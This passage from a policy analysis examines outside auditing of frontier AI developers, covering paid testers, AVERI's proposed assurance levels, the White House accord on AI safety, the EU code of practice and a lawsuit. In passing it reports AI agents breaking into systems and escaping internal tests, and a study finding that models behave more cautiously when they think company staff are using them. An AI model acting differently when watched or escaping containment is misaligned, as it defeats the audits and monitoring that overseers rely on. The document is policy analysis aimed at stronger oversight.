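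Customers also have power over a tester even when they do not try to influence its findings. After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models. Before they resumed, it asked testers to commit to checking that environments were sealed, confirming that tasks were solvable, telling models which systems were off limits and monitoring every run live. These sensible demands might have prevented the incidents, but a customer could also suspend testing after a bad result. A business with only a few large customers would also struggle to meet Anthropic's own standard of financial independence for evaluators.

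Commercial testers have expertise that developers need. Irregular employs computer security specialists, has worked with several rival developers and can run thousands of simulations in a few days. Donors can also pay for such work, and they recently promised METR nearly as much as Irregular raised from its investors. But METR has used its money for a much wider range of research, and a developer that needs a hacking test within days can't wait for a donor to become interested.

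Professional liability could make paid evaluators more careful. An accountant who negligently approves false accounts can be sued or lose a licence, and so has a reason to resist a client. AI testers have no comparable licence and have not agreed on what a competent test requires. The threat of lawsuits can also make a company disclose less. Irregular and its customers would not tell The Record whether any victims were considering legal action, and a lawyer worried about a lawsuit would probably have recommended the kind of vague account that Irregular published.

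Paid evaluators can still be useful critics in private. A developer that wants to fix its model has good reason to pay someone to find the flaws, and Irregular did warn OpenAI promptly. The public needs a stronger guarantee. Developers could sign contracts that guarantee the full fee whatever the result and let the tester disclose any serious incident after a fixed period, such as 30 days, without the customer's permission. Under a 30-day rule, Irregular could have disclosed Google's involvement by the end of August.

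## AVERI's proposal for full audits

Even with better contracts, paid testers such as Irregular would still examine one model for a few days at a time. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an American nonprofit, wants outsiders to audit whole AI companies, much as accountants audit their finances. Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in October 2024 after seven years there, launched AVERI in January 2026. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper he wrote with 47 co-authors, came out at the same time.

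In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes the institute as a think tank that wants to make outside audits "effective and universal". It plans to develop standards, build tools and run some pilot audits, but it does not want to become an audit firm, so it would earn no fees from the audits it recommends.

### Why audit the whole company

Brundage and colleagues want companies to publish more, but they doubt that publication alone can settle whether a company is safe. Readers often can't tell from a published test result exactly how the company ran the test, or whether it left out a worse result. They also expect public information to cover less of the risk over time, because companies may keep their most dangerous systems for internal use and may publish less about their safeguards as misuse grows.

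An accurate audit of one product can give a misleading picture of the company. An auditor who had examined only OpenAI's public products would have missed the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. A company can also loosen a filter or give a model a new tool after an audit, so that the audit no longer describes the product. Or it may protect its customer website well but its training servers badly, and a thief who copied the model weights from those servers could run the model without the public version's safeguards.

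AVERI wants auditors to examine a company's models and software, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. Unexplained computing time in hardware records could point to a large, undisclosed training run. Interviews can reveal whether staff follow the written release policy or routinely work around it.

The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. SB 53 does not address such social harms. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, has warned that industry proposals for outside assessment mostly target catastrophic risk and may miss civil rights harms, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). AVERI's audits would cover more than those proposals do, but they have no separate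 category for discrimination.

### The four assurance levels

The paper's AI Assurance Levels (AALs) measure how confident an auditor is in a finding, not how safe the company is. At the highest level, an auditor could conclude with great confidence that a company's security is very poor.

| Level | Duration | Access | Rough cost | Feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model; some internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
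| AAL-2, moderate | Months or longer | Partial view of a model's inner workings; sample logs, decision records, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Every model in full; authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | As AAL-3, plus unannounced inspections and hardware tests | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

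The authors call the costs very uncertain, and their dates for the top two levels assumed that significant investment would begin soon.

Suppose a company claims that its model weights are protected against theft by organised criminals, but two of the 50 servers that hold copies have a fault that a competent gang could exploit.

**AAL-1.** The auditor mainly tests how a model behaves, which reveals almost nothing about whether someone could steal it. To check the claim about theft, the auditor would read the security policy, interview a few key employees and collect a signed statement that all 50 servers comply. This could expose an obvious gap, such as a policy that doesn't cover theft by insiders, but not the two faulty servers. The auditor largely trusts the company's statements, so it would probably not catch a lie in the signed one.

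Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report among the first audits at this level, though METR does not claim to have conducted an audit. They concede that some professions would not call such limited work an audit.

At **AAL-2**, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, repeating some of the company's tests and checking that the model under audit is the one customers use. In the example, the auditor might inspect 10 of the 50 servers and compare their access logs with the list of authorised staff. A random sample of 10 would miss both faulty servers about 64% of the time. The auditor could improve the odds of finding a fault by hiring penetration testers, security specialists who attack a system with its owner's permission.

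Such an audit should catch carelessness, basic security failures and a company that reports only its best test results. But the auditor assumes that the sample is representative and that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. If the company left a server off the list it gave the auditor, no sample drawn from that list would include it.

At **AAL-3**, the auditors can look anywhere, so they would inspect all 50 servers and search the company's computing records for others. They would also monitor the systems continuously. If the company moved its weights to a new data centre, it would lose its certification or drop to a lower level until the auditors had checked the change. The auditors would catch most concealment, but they would have to trust their monitoring equipment and the hardware it runs on. A company that had secretly compromised either could still fool them.

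At **AAL-4**, the auditors assume that a well-funded company is trying to cheat. Several independently chosen teams inspect sites without notice, take hardware samples apart to look for tampering, and use logs that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. Employees can earn a bounty for reporting hidden computing or theft. In the example, the auditors should catch a company that had modified its chips to produce false records. They would still have to trust well-studied encryption methods, and they could miss a completely new way of cheating. The authors think governments might need this much certainty to verify a safety agreement between the United States and China.

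Even an AAL-4 audit could not prove that a criminal gang will never break in. If penetration testers get in easily, criminals with similar skills probably can too, but a gang with more time or a better idea might succeed even where the testers fail. The auditors could establish that the company had the protections it described and that those protections had survived serious attacks.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Both are modest targets, because a determined company could still deceive an auditor. It is unclear whether anyone has completed an AAL-2 audit. METR's assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026 had some elements of one, including interviews and internal records, but it covered the pace of AI research rather than the company as a whole.

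### Who should choose and pay the auditor

Before the energy company Enron collapsed, it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen was partly checking work it had helped design, and it could have lost both fees if Enron disliked an audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want AI audit firms to keep consulting separate from auditing and to avoid depending on any one client.

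Other professions often consider a firm's independence threatened when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. An auditor that served only five frontier developers, and charged them equally, would get 20% of its fees from each. AVERI acknowledges the problem and suggests that AI may need a higher threshold, or that auditors could take on other work. A higher threshold would be easier to meet, but it would let auditors depend more on each client.

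The paper also proposes that:

- lead auditors hold no direct equity in a company they audit;
- people wait before moving between an AI company and an auditor, in either direction;
- auditors disclose their financial ties and choose their own test methods;
- standard contracts stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor;
- auditors draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason.

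These rules would not fully remove the incentive to please a client, because an auditor whose fee does not depend on the result may still worry about being hired again. The authors suggest that insurers, regulators or business customers could pay instead, or that an industry-wide levy could fund the audits. They do not choose between these options, because there is little evidence about which works best, but they want progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

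Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund. A levy of just 0.01% on one company's $20 billion in annual revenue would raise $2 million, enough for an AAL-2 audit at the paper's lowest estimate. But a fund would help much less if each company could still choose its auditor, since the auditor would have the same reason to keep that company happy. Someone other than the companies would need to appoint the auditors.

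AAL-1 relies largely on an AI company's own staff to confirm its claims, and aviation shows the risk of any such scheme. By the time of the 737 MAX, whose two crashes killed 346 people, Boeing was certifying 96% of the aircraft's parts itself. Some Boeing employees were supposed to represent the regulator's interests, but 39% of them reported undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns.

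Embedding auditors in a company can also compromise their independence. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo warns that auditors who have desks at a company and go for drinks with its staff will find it hard to criticise their new friends. But he also says auditors need access to people more than to documents. Rotating the auditors might help, although each new team would have to learn how the company works.

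After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that inspects the auditors of public companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It could pay its staff more than a government agency could, and governments would approve its standards. But the PCAOB's record is mixed, and its inspections have repeatedly found auditors following procedures while paying too little attention to detail. An AI version would make carelessness riskier for auditors but would not guarantee good judgment.

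### What the companies prefer

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, set out a narrower role for outsiders in its August 2025 report. It supports outside assessments "where appropriate" and wants developers to decide when to bring in assessors and how deep the assessments should go. It says assessors should receive "only the minimum information necessary" and companies should protect assets such as training data and model weights.

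The Forum says outsiders can confirm a company's own tests, try different methods, or supply expertise the company lacks. In the last case they work more like contractors than auditors, because they help design the company's tests instead of checking its conclusions. A company that reports "third-party involvement" could mean any of these three roles.

AVERI's higher levels conflict with the idea of giving auditors only the minimum information they need. An auditor looking for something the company has hidden cannot say in advance which information is necessary, and the company has a strong incentive to define it narrowly. The Forum's approach is reasonable for confirming a specific test, and the Forum says its report does not cover broader auditing. But the approach offers no way to detect whether a company has left out the worst evidence.

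Some members have since gone further. Anthropic has given METR's staff access similar to its own employees', and OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would place outside evaluators inside frontier developers. Six companies have also promised the White House they will hire outside auditors by the end of 2026.

### Objections to full audits

OpenAI or Google could easily afford a few million dollars a year for audits, but Brundage and colleagues accept that some start-ups might abandon a product if they had to pay for even a basic one. They propose matching the level of assurance to the risk and automating more of the work.

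AVERI's cost estimates may be too low. Hall and Thompson (2026) point out in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that METR's team used about $400,000 of model access to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. That is within the price range of an entire AAL-1 audit, but it covered only the computing for a single incident. Automation will lower the cost of an audit only if auditors can trust the AI or check it cheaply, and METR's team could not fully trust the AI it used.

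Companies worry that auditors could leak trade secrets or help someone steal a model. The paper argues that businesses already show sensitive records to accountants and potential buyers. AI auditors could work on company premises, use company laptops, or divide the most sensitive material among themselves. Researchers are also developing software that lets an outsider test a model without seeing its weights, but they have tried it only on small systems not in commercial use.

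These measures protect the company's secrets, but someone still has to decide what the public may read. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, told Krywko that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and sometimes to regulators, publish a summary that the auditor confirms is fair, and send disputes to arbitration. This process would be much better than letting the company decide alone.

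The authors estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. In *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026), Brundage says "dream teams" could combine accountants, penetration testers, academics and staff from safety nonprofits. That would be enough to begin, but Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the development team. By that standard, few teams could audit a frontier developer today.

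Auditors might also refuse the riskiest clients, because one lawsuit could ruin a small firm. The paper proposes legal protection for auditors who follow good practice. Lawmakers would have to write this protection so that victims could still sue careless auditors.

No detailed, widely accepted criteria exist for a frontier AI audit. AVERI's staff helped write AEF-1, a first standard covering matters such as evaluators' access and independence, but Brundage calls it an early "bronze standard". Rigid rules would soon go out of date, and companies would learn to satisfy them without becoming safer, while vague rules would let companies look for a lenient auditor. AVERI proposes fixed goals and methods that change as the technology does, which is sensible but leaves most of the work to the proposed oversight body.

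Full audits also face a scientific problem that better rules cannot solve. In August 2026 the nonprofit lab Transluce reported that frontier models behave differently depending on who they think is using them. The effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to people they took for AI company employees. Older models sometimes showed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user, and newer ones no longer do. The assurance levels deal mainly with companies that deceive auditors, but a model that behaves better when examined could mislead both an honest company and its auditor. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to need stronger techniques for this, which nobody has yet.

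Financial auditors have long complained of an "expectations gap", in which the public thinks an audit rules out fraud but auditors promise much less. AI audits could easily create the same false assurance. The paper proposes withdrawing certificates when a system changes and having every report state its level, its scope and anything the auditor could not examine. This would help people who read the reports carefully, but companies would probably advertise only that they were "independently audited".

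An accurate audit can also fail to change what a company does. Miranda Bogen of CDT, who once led responsible AI strategy at Meta, says that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", as quoted by Broadband Breakfast. The AVERI paper largely agrees, saying that verifying a company's claims has little value if those claims are trivial, and that audits need good standards and strong incentives to follow them. Without those, a company could pay for an excellent audit, learn that its security was poor and carry on as before.

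### Whether insurers and customers will demand audits

Fire and product-safety testing grew partly because buyers and insurers wanted proof of safety. The safety mark of UL, an American testing organisation, now appears on 22 billion products a year. Brundage and colleagues hope for something similar in AI. If a hospital's insurance premium depended on whether it used an audited model, developers who wanted its business would have a reason to pay for an audit.

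Insurers often need government approval before they exclude AI-related harm from their policies. The paper urges governments to decide these requests quickly. A business that assumes its existing policy covers a chatbot's mistakes has little reason to buy specialised cover or ask about audits.

Insurance is likely to work best for ordinary failures, such as an AI agent that deletes a customer's files. According to the paper, it suits the risks of using AI better than the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models, partly because policies limit what the insurer pays. If a policy pays at most $50 million, a 1% chance of a $50 million accident and a 1% chance of a $50 billion catastrophe both cost the insurer an expected $500,000. The insurer therefore has no financial reason to distinguish between the two risks, though the difference matters to everyone else.

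The AI Underwriting Company (AIUC) writes standards for AI and specialises in insuring against its failures. Its AIUC-1 certificate covers AI agents, such as a customer-service system that a business builds on somebody else's model. A buyer can learn something from it about how the agent handles data or resists manipulation, but not whether the developer of the underlying model protects its weights or monitors its internal systems. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a business built on a frontier model is fully credible only if someone has audited the model too. On that view, AIUC-1 cannot replace an audit of OpenAI or Anthropic, though it could create demand for one.

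AIUC has a better reason than most certifiers to be strict, because an insurer loses money when it underestimates a risk. But it would also sell few policies if few businesses could meet its standard. It is unclear how much an AIUC-1 certificate reduces what a business pays for insurance.

Large customers could have more influence. The paper recommends that governments require audits before buying AI for health care or defence. Kahn adds that investors may demand audits too, since a listed company that had neglected them could face shareholder lawsuits after an accident. Anthropic could face this risk after its planned share sale. But a developer that sells little to governments or businesses can ignore such pressure, so only a legal requirement would cover every developer. The paper names Safe Superintelligence as a company that does not prioritise selling products.

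### Who funds AVERI

By its launch, AVERI had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, which would pay for 14 staff and two years of work. Its donors include AIUC, Coefficient Giving and current and former employees of frontier AI companies, none of them executives. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered it free use of their models.

Brundage told Kahn that the employees "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. That may be true, and people who fund a group that wants to scrutinise their employer are not obviously trying to protect it. But they may own shares whose value depends on how strict the audits are. METR refuses gifts from such donors for this reason. AVERI has less need to, because it does not plan to judge individual companies routinely, but its pilot audits could require it to do so.

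Brundage said that AIUC sees the value of audits in checking compliance with the standards it writes. This explains the company's donation, but it is also a commercial interest. Two of the paper's authors work at AIUC, and the paper calls insurers "natural principals for auditing services", meaning well placed to hire the auditors. The argument has merit, since insurers lose money when they misjudge risk, and the paper does not go as far as recommending that they take on the role. Even so, an insurance company has helped to fund and write the case for giving insurers more influence over audits.

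Brundage says that no donor provides most of AVERI's money. In his announcement, he names the donor organisations but does not say how much each gave or which developers employ the individual donors. Under the paper's proposal, auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and AVERI could set an example by publishing those details about its own funding.

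## The White House accord and its auditors

Six of the largest AI companies have promised the White House they will hire outside auditors, though the promise is much looser than what AVERI proposes. On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, so the accord is not limited to future superhuman systems.

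### Four promises

The accord is about a page long, plus signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four commitments for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

- The company puts controls in place to monitor what its models can do and whether they are aligned, during both training and deployment. The controls cover risks such as hacking and biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from breaking into systems.
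- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure the company acts on them.

Large companies have their accounts checked in much the same way. The board committee could be the most useful part, because warnings can reach it without going through managers who might prefer to ignore them. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored security concerns its staff had raised months before the Hugging Face break-in. An internal team that answered only to the same executives might have been ignored too.

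The accord lists dangers to monitor but sets no minimum standard for the controls, so each company decides how much risk to accept and which safeguards are enough.

Mark Zuckerberg appears to have been the accord's main author. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a state dinner the week before. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg circulated a draft before the White House lunch where the executives agreed to it, and that Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped win support. It makes sense to involve companies because they know better than most officials what controls they can build, but Meta had little reason to write a penalty into rules it would have to follow.

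Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch, but neither company signed. Both companies had signed the 2023 White House pledges, and it is unclear why they didn't sign this time.

### Who would enforce it

Nobody has the job of punishing a company that breaks the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". According to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, he also said he would appoint someone to oversee it and suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over "the whole enterprise". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force, a government task force that now meets with the companies.

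Trump defended self-policing partly by arguing that the models' complexity makes it "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". The difficulty is real, but private auditors face it as much as government inspectors do. If outsiders cannot understand the models well enough to regulate them, the accord's third promise would also achieve little.

The accord has defenders outside the administration. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation, but notes that it leaves other questions unanswered. Self-regulation can adapt faster than a statute. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) is less favorable and sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

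A company that lied about keeping the accord would still face some legal risk. If a large developer falsely claimed that an auditor had approved its controls against catastrophic risk, California's attorney general might be able to sue under SB 53, which bans misleading statements about such risks. That ban would not cover a company that admitted it had hired no auditor.

### The dates agreed in December

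The accord set no deadlines, but on 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on some, which Stan lists. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the accord as "nonbinding", and the deadlines do not change that.

| Deadline | What each company promised | How the public could check |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Only if the company describes the team |
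| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor | Only if the company or the auditor says so |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | By reading the announcement |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Only if the company publishes them |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene the board's independent committee so that it can check the company's compliance | Only if the company reports the meeting |

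A company must hire an auditor by the end of December, but Stan points out that the auditor has no deadline for finishing. A company could sign a contract on 31 December and receive the first report in 2028 without breaking its promise.

The order of the deadlines is also awkward. An auditor needs criteria to check a company against, but companies don't have to put their minimum standards in place until a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. The companies also write those standards themselves, so an auditor might confirm that a company meets its own standard without assessing whether the standard is any good.

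The board committee may have little to read at its first meeting. If a company hires its auditor on the last day allowed, the auditor has 31 days to learn how the company works, test the controls and write a report before the end of January. The committee would probably have to rely on the company's own staff for information. Under the accord, each company need only "aim" to hold the meeting.

Still, the dates improve the accord, because outsiders can check a dated promise more easily, as they did after Seoul. On 1 January 2027, reporters can ask six companies to name their auditors.

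### Who the auditors are

As of early December, it is unclear which auditors the six companies have chosen. Anthropic has the most obvious candidates, because it already has METR staff working inside the company and a partnership with Accenture on embedded evaluation. METR says it has never claimed to audit anyone, but the accord also accepts an "evaluator". Anthropic might therefore argue that it has kept this promise without bringing in anyone new.

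In *What boards need to know about the White House Accord*, Smith, Link and colleagues (2026) of EY, one of the world's largest accounting firms, advise directors on overseeing AI more actively. EY sells both audits and advice, and nothing in the accord appears to forbid a firm like it from helping a board design its controls and then auditing them. The firm would then be checking its own work, as Arthur Andersen partly did at Enron.

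The accord requires an independent assessment but does not define who may carry one out, what makes an assessor independent, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai, the chief executive of the audit firm Schellman, calls this gap a "giant loophole" in the headline of her article. The 2023 pledges had the same flaw. O'Brien and Miller of the Associated Press reported at the time that they called for outside oversight without saying who would audit the technology.

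Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, independent review of their work, and disclosure of commercial ties before an assessment begins. These are ordinary rules in financial auditing, and most of them would cost an AI company very little.

Her firm would benefit from such rules, as the article discloses. Schellman is already accredited for some of its AI work, which would give it an advantage over competitors if companies had to use accredited assessors. But Desai recommends accreditation only "where appropriate", and she accepts that a background in assurance does not qualify someone to judge every part of an AI system. Model testers understand how models behave and how attackers exploit them, while auditors know how to examine records and management. A good audit of the accord's controls would need both kinds of expertise, a combination few organisations have.

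Desai also mentions a joint service from AIUC, the AI insurance company, and the AICPA, a professional body for accountants. It combines AIUC's certificate for AI agents with SOC 2, a common examination of how a business protects its customers' data, and repeats the technical tests every quarter. The repeated tests would be worth copying because a model can change several times a year. But Google's directors could not learn from a certificate for agents whether Google's controls work during training.

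Auditing is harder when the auditor finds something bad. In Desai's example, an evaluator discovers a serious security flaw, and the developer disputes the finding or tries to narrow the assessment. The accord says the company should fix the problems its auditors identify, but if the company can pressure its auditor to call a problem minor or leave it out, the board committee will never know there is anything to fix.

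### Two audits that keep the same promise

Suppose two invented developers, Alder and Birch, use the same software to catch AI agents that break into computer systems. At both companies, the software monitors the products customers use, but someone forgot to connect it to internal tests. Neither company knows about the gap.

Alder hires the consultancy that designed the software, gives it three weeks, and asks it to examine only the customer products. The consultants stage 200 break-ins, the software catches 196, and they report that Alder's controls detect 98% of attempts.

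Birch hires a firm with no other ties to the company, gives it six months and lets it look anywhere. The firm stages the same 200 break-ins in the customer products, and the software again catches 196. It then stages 200 more in internal tests, and the software catches none. The firm reports that Birch detects 98% of attempts in customer products and 0% in internal tests, or 49% overall.

Both companies hired an auditor by the deadline, and both reports are accurate. Alder's audit would be around the lowest of AVERI's assurance levels, or below it, while Birch's would be closer to the second. A customer who saw only the headline figures would choose Alder, although both companies have the same flaw. Birch would know about the flaw and could fix it, but Alder wouldn't learn about it until an agent escaped from a test, which is roughly how OpenAI learned that its own containment had failed.

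A critic could argue that Alder has broken the accord by having only its customer products audited, because the first promise covers training as well as deployment and the auditor is supposed to assess whether those controls work. Alder could reply that the accord does not require one audit to cover everything, and that it will examine internal tests next time. The critic might well be right, but nobody has the authority to settle the argument.

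Publishing one page about each audit would expose most of the difference. The page could name the auditor and list its other work for the company, the systems it did and did not examine, and the dates. None of that would help a hacker or a competitor much. But under the accord, the auditors' reports go to the board committee, and none of the four commitments Mascellino describes requires a company to publish anything.

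### What a binding rule could add

The accord allows for legislation, stating that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps", as Rugaber and colleagues report. The administration is in no hurry to legislate. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. On the day of the signing, opponents in the Senate blocked a bill that would have required safety reviews.

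The government has its own voluntary scheme. Newsday reports that an order Trump signed in June 2026 lets federal officials examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release. The developer does not pay these officials, which removes one of the problems with a hired auditor, but a developer that wants to release a model quickly can decline to take part.

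Some of the companies have asked for more than this. Dario Amodei called for "mandatory safety testing" in July, two months before he signed the accord, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Signing a weaker agreement does not contradict that, and on the day he signed, he told reporters that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". Microsoft did not sign the accord, but its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) goes further, saying the law should require government testing of the most advanced models before release, alongside the developers' own tests and independent assessment. The company also wants governments to build on practices the industry has already developed, which would give companies like Microsoft a lot of influence over the tests.

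The FRONTIER Act, the main proposal in Congress for compulsory outside checks, would place evaluators inside frontier developers by law. A company could then not end the arrangement after a critical report, which the accord allows. The details of the law would matter as much as the requirement itself. Anthropic's draft bill, for example, would have written Desai's loophole into federal law by letting evaluators certify themselves.

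Duball reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson called agreement "elusive" and said technical progress had "rendered obsolete" the proposals in an earlier House task force report. Congress also has little time, because any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors would have to start again.

The European Union's AI Act already requires developers to assess and reduce the risks of their most powerful general-purpose models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Developers that sign its chapter on safety and security agree to test these models themselves and to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate them. To qualify, the outsiders need expertise in the particular risk, experience of testing models and adequate information security.

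There are two exceptions. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It can also skip it if it searched early, for example with a public call lasting 20 working days, and found no suitable evaluator, but it must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is sensible while there are so few evaluators, but a developer could abuse it by offering terms that no good evaluator would accept.

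Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act's binding duties. The act lets the European Commission fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% would be $600 million, while SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. The Commission could only start imposing these fines in August 2026, so it is too early to say how strictly it will treat a missing or weak evaluation.

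Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, and xAI signed the chapter on safety and security. Amazon and Microsoft also signed, which suggests that they are willing to let outsiders test their models even though they are not part of the White House accord. Meta declined to sign the code, although its chief executive drafted the accord.

The code's rule on outside evaluation is about testing a model, whereas the accord's auditors are supposed to check whether a company's controls work, including during training. A law that combined the accord's scope with the code's definition of a qualified evaluator would be stronger than either.

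### A lawsuit to stop development

Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that only "robust legal liability", regulation and a change to the race between developers could reduce the harm from AI. Companies already take liability seriously. Duball notes that Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus about "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

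On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* that the plaintiffs want to block further development of the most advanced models. The defendants are all the accord's signatories except Nvidia. The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and quotes the companies' leaders on the danger to humanity.

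The nonprofits face serious obstacles. Private plaintiffs who sue under California's unfair competition law generally have to show that they lost money or property because of the practice, and a risk of future catastrophe has not yet caused such a loss. An organisation can sometimes meet this requirement by showing that it diverted staff and money to deal with the problem. Even then, a judge may hesitate to halt a national industry under a general consumer law when Congress has chosen not to act.

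The suit could still matter if it survives the early stages, because the plaintiffs could then demand internal documents that no voluntary auditor is entitled to see. Unfortunately, it could also make companies less candid. In Amodei's essays and the employees' letter on pacing, people with inside knowledge told the public about the risks with unusual frankness. If statements like these become evidence in court, company lawyers will advise executives to stop making them.

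The accord may be useful to both sides. The companies can point to it as proof that they take reasonable precautions. The nonprofits can reply that the companies accepted that they needed outside auditors when they signed it. They can also ask whether the companies had any when they built the models they now sell.
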